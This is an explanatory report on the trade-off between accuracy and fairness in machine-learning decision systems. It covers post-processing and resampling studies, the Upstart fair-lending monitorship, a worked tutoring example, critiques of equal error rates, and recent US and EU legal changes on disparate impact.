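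They corrected the predictions by post-processing, ranking people by predicted risk within each group and then dividing the places between groups so that the true positive rates matched. They chose this division using one period's data and tested it on a later period, as an agency would have to do.

Without a correction, the true positive rate was 50% higher for white people than for others in the Kansas data, and the disparity reached 250% in El Salvador. The correction greatly reduced these disparities, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but each problem had only five to ten test periods, so a small loss would be hard to detect. The one-point limit is more informative than the significance tests, and in Kansas it amounts to five of the 500 places.

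A simple example shows why the loss can be so small. Suppose a programme has 500 places, and 1,500 people in each of two groups will be booked into jail. The model's top 500 include 170 of these people from group one and 120 from group two, so precision is 58% and group one's true positive rate is 42% higher. The agency then moves 50 places from group one to group two. If those who lose a place each have a 52% chance of being booked and those who gain one have a 48% chance, the programme reaches 26 fewer people who will be booked in group one and 24 more in group two. That makes 144 in each group, and precision falls only to 57.6%.

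The loss is small because the people on either side of the cut-off have similar risks. The disparity disappears because the programme reaches only about a tenth of the people in need, so moving a few places changes the ratio a lot.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. They expect larger losses when a programme has more places, because the agency would be choosing among people with lower risks and would have to move more places to equalise the rates. But when they varied the number of places in the Kansas data, precision stayed almost the same with and without the correction. They also expect larger losses if the model predicts much better for one group than another. They did not test either explanation directly, so it is unclear how far the result applies to other programmes.

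### Resampling on the same four problems

Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) tested pre-processing on the same four problems in a follow-up study, *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*. They duplicated or removed training records in six ways. Four of these gave both groups the same base rate, as Kamiran and Calders's weights also aim to do, although the common rate was different. They used the same accuracy and disparity measures as before.

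In the crowdfunding data, all four methods that equalised base rates reduced the disparity, and many of the six methods helped in El Salvador. But none of the six produced fair results for housing inspections or mental health outreach. Changing the base rate in only one group sometimes created large disparities in the opposite direction.

Deleting the sensitive attribute produced a similar pattern. It reduced the disparity somewhat for crowdfunding and school dropout, had no effect on housing inspections and made the mental health model slightly less fair. Lamba and colleagues suggest that resampling and deletion may both work by keeping the model from using group membership. This explanation fits the theory of reweighting, which also suggests why both methods can fail when other features carry the group differences.

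Removing records gave much the same results as duplicating them, so the smaller training sets did not noticeably harm the models. But Lamba and colleagues conclude that developers cannot tell in advance whether resampling will work or how much it will reduce accuracy. Developers would have to try several versions on their own data.

Setting a separate threshold for each group worked in all four cases with a negligible loss of precision. Other methods reduced precision much more. When Lamba and colleagues looked for a fair model among the many they had already trained, removing the disparity in the crowdfunding data reduced precision by nearly half. The small loss in the earlier study therefore depended on the method as well as on the limited number of places.

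### The Upstart monitorship

US lenders generally cannot use group membership in a credit model, which rules out both separate thresholds for each group and a reweighted model that takes the sensitive attribute as an input. The most detailed public account of the alternatives covers Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans. After two advocacy groups raised concerns about its use of educational data, they and Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor in 2020.

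The monitor measured fairness by the adverse impact ratio for loan approvals, which is closer to demographic parity than to separation. In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) criticise this traditional focus on equal outcomes because it overlooks differences in how accurately models predict creditworthiness.

The monitor found a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants, the level at which it looked for alternatives. It searched through many combinations of variables and training settings for models that would narrow the gap. To measure accuracy, it used Upstart's own error score, which covers both default and early repayment. The formula for this score is confidential, so outsiders cannot convert it into MSE or R². Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) describes two of the alternatives:

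| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, reaching at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew was false. They also show that Upstart's revenue would rise, because it earns a fee for each accepted loan, while the lenders and investors who supply the money would bear the direct loss.

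The monitor and Upstart disagreed about whether a rise of 4.8 points was acceptable. US law can require a lender to adopt a less discriminatory model that serves its business needs comparably well, but regulators have not set a numerical limit. The monitor divided Upstart's data into five parts to calculate how much the existing model's average error might vary by chance. The standard error was 10 points, so it treated any alternative within 10 points of the existing model as comparable. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

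Upstart instead compares two models on the same parts of the data, using at least 15 comparisons, and tests whether the average difference could be due to chance. This is a better way to detect a loss of accuracy. Suppose the existing model has errors of 500, 520, 540, 560 and 580 on five parts of the data, and an alternative is 5 points worse on every part. The alternative is less accurate, but its average error of 545 is well within one standard error (14 points) of the existing model's average of 540.

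The monitor's margin for acceptable loss also depends on how much testing the lender does. The monitor calculated that using 15 parts instead of five would halve the margin to about 5 points, even if the business stayed the same. Model 2 would only just meet that smaller margin.

However, Upstart's test cannot show whether a loss matters, because with enough data it could detect a difference too small to affect any lender. For its own updates, Upstart usually requires an improvement of at least 1 point to justify the expense. By that standard a loss of 4.8 points is not trivial, but a threshold based partly on the cost of an update may not be the right one for judging a fairer model.

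The monitor also tested whether a loss of accuracy measured during development would last. It trained a simplified version of the existing model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On held-out loans from 2014 to 2018, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's, but on loans from early 2019 it was only 0.4 points higher. The alternative did better on two of the five parts of the later data.

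This suggests that part of the measured loss may disappear when conditions change, but it is only one test over one quarter. The monitor had also used data up to 2021 to choose which variables to remove, so the later loans were not completely new to the alternative model. Upstart knows the outcomes only of loans it approved, so neither model was tested on rejected applicants.

The parties never resolved the dispute. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) reports that Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but rejected this one. Upstart argued that its business depends on giving lenders and investors the most accurate predictions possible. The monitor replied that some other lenders accept results up to 5% worse on their own accuracy measures. It also warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt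 a fairer model, because developers have already optimised the existing one for the chosen measure.

Upstart told the monitor that it had developed its own method for finding fairer models, but the monitor did not verify the results. The monitor also did not formally recommend Model 2, because Upstart had updated its lending model before the analysis was complete. The estimated losses for both alternatives therefore come from historical data and simulated loan decisions, with no results from actual lending to check them against.

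## When a modest loss of accuracy is a fair price

The central question in the Upstart dispute was whether a measured loss of accuracy was acceptable. No formula can settle that, but an institution can make the choice clearer by working out how much accuracy it loses for each reduction in disparity and who bears the loss.

### The price of each reduction in disparity

A simple price is the fall in R² divided by the fall in disparity. The table calculates it from Xi and Yu's results on the crime data, using the yes-or-no attribute:

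| Method | Mutual information removed | R² lost | R² lost per 0.01 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairReweighing (kernel) | 0.168 | 0.059 | 0.0035 |
| FairReweighing (neighbours) | 0.169 | 0.064 | 0.0038 |
| Berk and colleagues' penalty | 0.148 | 0.073 | 0.0049 |
| Demographic parity | 0.145 | 0.078 | 0.0054 |
| Pairwise fairness | 0.126 | 0.152 | 0.0121 |

Later reductions usually cost more than earlier ones, so this measure favours methods that stop early, but FairReweighing still had the lowest price.

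The loss of accuracy can also vary a lot within one method. On the law school data, the MSE figures imply a loss of about 0.0015 with the neighbours version and 0.010 with the kernel version. Because of Xi and Yu's rounding, the first figure could be anywhere from zero to about 0.003.

Accuracy falls faster as the correction gets larger, which an average rate of loss doesn't show. In the earlier example of two equally large groups with average grades of 3.2 and 2.8, students from different groups who go on to earn the same grade receive predictions that differ by 0.2 on average. Closing that gap lowers R² from 0.625 to 0.571, an average of 0.027 for each tenth of a grade point. But closing the first tenth lowers R² by only 0.013, while closing the second lowers it by 0.040.

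The accuracy lost per unit of disparity removed also depends on how disparity is measured. For small violations, mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap removes about three quarters of the mutual information for a quarter of the total accuracy loss. Removing the last quarter loses about nine times as much accuracy per unit of mutual information as removing the rest. A figure for accuracy lost per unit therefore means little without the measure and the amount of disparity already removed.

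Taufiq and colleagues argue against setting the same limit on disparity for every dataset. They compare a community where crime rates are the same for all racial groups with one where historical factors have made them unequal. Requiring a disparity below 10% in both communities would reduce accuracy much more in the second.

### The same loss in errors and money

A fall in R² from 0.625 to 0.571 is easier to judge by its effect on a decision. Suppose the school in the grades example has 1,000 students and offers tutoring to everyone it predicts will finish below 3.0, the grade they need to keep a scholarship. Tutoring a student costs $1,000 and is worth $2,000 if the student would otherwise finish below 3.0. Each mistake about who needs tutoring then loses $1,000, either because the school tutors a student who does not need it or because a student misses help worth $1,000 more than it costs.

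If grades and predictions follow bell curves, the expected errors are as follows. Group one has the higher average grade.

| Error | Unconstrained model | Model satisfying separation |
|---|---|---|
| Group one, needs tutoring but gets no offer | 69 | 41 |
| Group one, gets an unnecessary offer | 32 | 71 |
| Group two, needs tutoring but gets no offer | 32 | 71 |
| Group two, gets an unnecessary offer | 69 | 41 |
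| Total | 202 | 224 |

Separation adds 22 errors, which cost $22,000, or $22 per student. Among students who need tutoring, the share offered it rises from 51% to 71% in group one and falls from 91% to 80% in group two. The gap between the groups shrinks by about 31 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $700 per point.

The $22 average combines opposite effects on the two groups. In group two, which has the lower grades, 39 more students miss tutoring they need, while in group one the number falls by 28. A school that adopted separation to help the students with lower grades would be disappointed.

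The result reverses if the school uses the same predictions for admissions and accepts everyone predicted to earn at least 3.0. The correction then lowers the number of applicants wrongly rejected from 69 to 41 in group two, but raises it from 32 to 71 in group one. The correction hurts group two when a low prediction brings help and benefits it when a low prediction means rejection, even though the model and its R² are the same in both cases.

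### The case for paying

One argument for accepting a modest loss of accuracy is that errors tied to group membership are a distinct wrong. Any imperfect model will underestimate some students, but a model that systematically underestimates the successful members of one group lowers their scores because of other people's results. If schools, employers and lenders use similar models, this may happen to the same people repeatedly.

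Critics reply that nobody knows in advance who will succeed, so an institution can treat people alike only if they look alike on the evidence it has at the time. The two sides therefore disagree about whether people count as similar when they turn out to have the same outcome or when they have the same estimated chance of success.

Hardt, Price and Srebro defend separation on more practical grounds, arguing that it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can then reduce it by collecting better data. Xi and Yu likewise favour separation because it rewards reducing errors in every group.

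The Gaussian formula supports this argument. If better data raised the share of within-group variation that the school's model explains from 50% to 80%, separation would lower R² by 0.008 instead of 0.054. But the institution loses this incentive if it can give everyone the same prediction, so a separation requirement must be paired with an accuracy requirement.

### When equal error rates do harm

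*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) argues that fairness criteria for predictions can harm the groups they are meant to help because they ignore what happens after the prediction. It cites evidence that risk assessments that leave out gender overestimate women's chances of reoffending, which may lead courts to detain more women. This evidence is a good argument against deleting the sensitive attribute, but it isn't direct evidence against separation. The tutoring example is more relevant, because separation itself leaves more students in group two without help.

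Chohlas-Wood and colleagues would instead have officials specify how much they value different outcomes, then search for the policy that best reflects those values. Their main example is a hypothetical programme that offers rides to court to clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. Clients who miss a court date can be arrested and jailed.

Researchers used records of 22,283 cases to estimate who would miss court without a ride. They assumed that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who received one would attend. Giving rides to the people who would benefit most per dollar favours those who live near the courthouse, and Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away. Under this policy, with a budget of about $80,000, the county would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. Officials might accept somewhat lower attendance in return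 for more equal spending.

In a simplified version with two equally large groups, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also tested a policy with equal false negative rates. Under this policy, among people who would attend only with a ride, the same share in each group goes without one. No other policy with the same division of rides achieved higher attendance, but the result did not produce the balance their hypothetical policymaker wanted. Equal error rates therefore need not be the best compromise, although a policymaker with different priorities could have preferred them.

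Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023): error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group. A group with many people far from the cut-off will have different error rates from a group with many people near it, even if the institution applies the same standard to everyone.

Under its unconstrained model, the school offers tutoring to any student with at least a 50% chance of finishing below 3.0. Tutoring then reaches 91% of the students who need it in group two but only 51% in group one, largely because more of those in group two are well below 3.0. To satisfy separation, the school has to raise the threshold to 66% for group two and lower it to 34% for group one.

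Part of this objection does not apply when the outcome is a number. Separation compares students with exactly the same grade. It does not require equal error rates among everyone below 3.0, which is why the corrected model still reaches 80% of the students below 3.0 in one group and 71% in the other. But the unequal standards remain, and they are hard to defend to a group two student with a 60% chance of losing a scholarship.

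### Reaching parity by making a group worse off

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object that many fairness methods "level down", achieving parity partly or entirely by making predictions worse for the group that was doing better. They argue that this is often the wrong goal in areas such as medicine, where it can mean missing more illnesses in one group without finding more in another. They would rather set minimum standards that every group's results must meet.

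Reweighting can level down, narrowing the gap in missed cases by making one group's results worse. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, the share of the narrowing that came from this ranged from 15% when that group was the majority to 74% when it was a minority. An institution can't tell these cases apart from a single figure for the remaining disparity, so it needs to see each group's error rates before and after the correction.

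The school could instead level up, keeping the original standard for group two and using the more generous one for group one. Nobody would lose a place, and 28 more students in group one would get tutoring they need. The gap would shrink by 20 percentage points instead of 31, and the net cost would be $11,000 instead of $22,000. But the school would have to pay for 67 more places, whereas full separation left the total at 500.

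With a fixed number of places, helping more people in one group means helping fewer in another. Levelling up is therefore possible only if the institution can expand what it offers. If it can't, the objection to levelling down depends on whose need is greater.

### When the lost accuracy may not be a loss

These arguments assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. If the labels are biased, a measured loss of accuracy can be a gain, as in the earlier loan example. Ionescu and colleagues point to mortgage records in which Black applicants were less likely to be approved than equally qualified white applicants, so a model that departs from those decisions may be making better ones.

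Label bias does not justify every loss of accuracy, though. It can raise or lower a group's recorded base rate, so the analyst needs to know which it has done. Xi and Yu leave it to experts in the field, not software developers, to judge whether the outcomes are fair.

That judgement needs evidence from outside the training data. For a medical model, a hospital could screen a random sample from every group and compare the results with its existing records. Without such evidence, people can deny that a loss of accuracy is real or insist that the records are right, depending on which conclusion they prefer.

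### How much loss US law allows

US law does not generally require separation. But under several statutes an institution can be liable for disparate impact, which means disadvantaging a group without sufficient justification, even unintentionally. In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act requires employers to show that a practice with a disparate impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of requiring workers to lift 100 pounds. This may exclude more women than men, so it is illegal unless business necessity justifies it.

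An employer that passes this test can still lose if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The statutes do not specify how much accuracy the alternative may lose, so the wording of the standard for alternatives matters. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains that some courts in housing cases ask whether another policy could achieve the "same or similar goals". According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), a June 2026 Justice Department opinion calls for workers to prove that an "equally effective" alternative exists.

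A model that costs an extra $22 per person might achieve "similar" goals, but it would be harder to call it "equally effective". A court's view would also depend heavily on whether it looked at R², the number of errors or the added cost, since the same correction lowers R² by 9%, raises errors by 11% and adds only $22 per person.

An institution that satisfies separation could still face a disparate-impact claim, because such claims usually begin with a difference in selection rates. If an employer selected applicants the way the school admits them, the unconstrained model would accept 21% of group two and 79% of group one. With separation, the rates would be 34% and 66%. The ratio between them would rise from 0.26 to 0.52, still far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

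### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has been abandoning disparate-impact liability since 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order directs agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The order's stated reason, which the housing department quotes in its proposal, is that the threat of lawsuits has kept businesses from hiring on merit.

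The change has gone furthest in lending. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule ending its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports. The rule took effect in July. It removed the effects test, a provision largely unchanged since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Center opposes the rule and represents two organisations that sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn parts of it. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out their case.

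Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations under that Act, which it says would leave courts to interpret the statute (HUD, 2026).

In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets and applies them. The opinion did not change the statute, and a lawyer explains in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that private plaintiffs can still bring these claims.

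The EEOC also plans to withdraw its long-standing guidelines on how employers can justify a selection test with unequal results. It has sent the plan to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree says the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act applies to programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the health department did the same on 24 July 2026, and HUD proposed a similar change in August. These changes matter more than those in housing or employment because private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination.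 Once an agency removes its rule, there may be nobody left who can bring a Title VI disparate-impact case against a programme it funds.

HUD argues that disparate-impact liability pushes institutions to use race deliberately to avoid unequal results, a practice the Constitution restricts. The same argument could be made against the corrections themselves. Reweighting by race uses each person's race in training, and the Gaussian results show that a model often needs race as an input to achieve separation. Title VII goes further for employers and forbids them to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race. The most accurate way to achieve separation could therefore carry the greatest legal risk.

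### State and European rules

State laws differ on whether unequal results are enough for liability. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. A Texas law that took effect the same month prohibits AI systems developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. A company using one hiring model in both states might need to justify a disparity in Illinois that would not by itself violate the Texas law.

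The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with training data. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk uses include school admissions, hiring and credit scoring. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not specify how much accuracy a provider may give up to reduce bias, and it does not require separation or any other specific fairness criterion.

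Article 10 also allows providers to process sensitive data such as race when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The permission could cover calculating weights before training, but it does not clearly cover a model that uses each person's race for every prediction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission beyond high-risk systems and postponing the rules for those systems.

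Under EU equality law, a practice that puts a racial group at a disadvantage must pursue a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. An organisation that rejects a fairer model because it is very slightly less accurate may struggle to show that its existing model is necessary, but this law does not set a figure for an acceptable loss of accuracy either.

### How much accuracy people say they would give up

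Surveys might show what loss of accuracy the public considers fair, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues surveyed 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025 (*People can change, and patterns can be broken*, 2026). Each person considered an automated system used for prison sentences, mortgages, medical insurance or hiring. Some then chose between less bias and more accuracy, while others answered questions about different trade-offs.

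| Decision | Chose strong bias with correct results | Chose moderate bias with slightly incorrect results | Total favouring accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentences | 45% | 35% | 80% |
| Medical insurance | 45% | 33% | 78% |
| Mortgages | 43% | 32% | 75% |
| Hiring | 37% | 31% | 68% |

The wording probably contributed to these large majorities. Bosri and colleagues represented bias as favouritism towards brunettes, who are not a group with a history of discrimination in lending or sentencing. The most biased hiring option "strongly favors brunettes; otherwise, it provides the correct chance of being hired", while the unbiased option gave a "highly incorrect" chance. Nobody could choose to remove most of the bias with only a small loss of accuracy, the choice that reweighting often presents.

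The participants gave fairness some weight. In the hiring scenario, 76% of those asked chose less bias over preventing an employee from finding out whose data had trained the system. Many participants also regarded biased results as inaccurate, so they may not have seen fairness and accuracy as separate goals.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues got a very different response when they polled 136 Americans about rides to court. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents read about a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents lived farther from the courthouse and their rides cost more. They then chose how to divide the rides, knowing that a more equal division would mean more missed court dates.

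The vast majority of respondents gave up some court appearances to give Black clients more rides. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about half of the rides on average, although preferences varied widely within each party. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar poll of 144 people, whose preferences also varied widely.

These polls concern the division of a benefit, so they are closer to demographic parity than to separation. They also give respondents concrete information about the people affected, unlike the survey about brunettes. In *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (2017), respondents instead read about a program much more likely to rate Black defendants as high risk than white ones, even when neither would reoffend, which is close to a violation of equalized odds. They also read a warning that removing the disparity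 could increase crime or send more low-risk defendants to jail.

People may not value the specific error rates that separation equalises either. The survey in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) found that participants cared most about equal accuracy across groups. Of the two conditions in equalized odds, equal false positive rates came second for age and gender, while equal true positive rates had almost no weight.

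None of these surveys asked how much R² people would give up, or how many additional errors they would accept, for a given reduction in disparity. An institution could ask the people affected by showing them a table like the tutoring one, with the errors in each group and the cost of each option.

### Where the positions agree

Both supporters and critics of separation have reason to reject a loss of accuracy that another available method would avoid, such as the extra loss from the pairwise method on the crime data. They can also agree that a correction meant to help a group has failed if it leaves that group with more of the errors that harm it most, as in the tutoring programme.

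A loss of accuracy is easiest to accept when it has little effect on the decisions made and the people on either side of the cut-off have similar needs. The public programmes described earlier came close to meeting these conditions. Good independent evidence of label bias can also make a correction acceptable to both its supporters and its critics, because critics who care about consequences have no reason to preserve accuracy on false records.

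Using the school's predictions for admissions is a harder case. Separation would prevent 28 wrongful rejections in group two and add 39 in group one. Someone who thinks it is a distinct wrong for errors to depend on group membership could accept that exchange, but someone who wants the same standard for everyone would not. A more precise estimate of the loss of accuracy would not change either person's mind. Better data on applicants would reduce the number of students wrongly rejected and make the choice less harmful.
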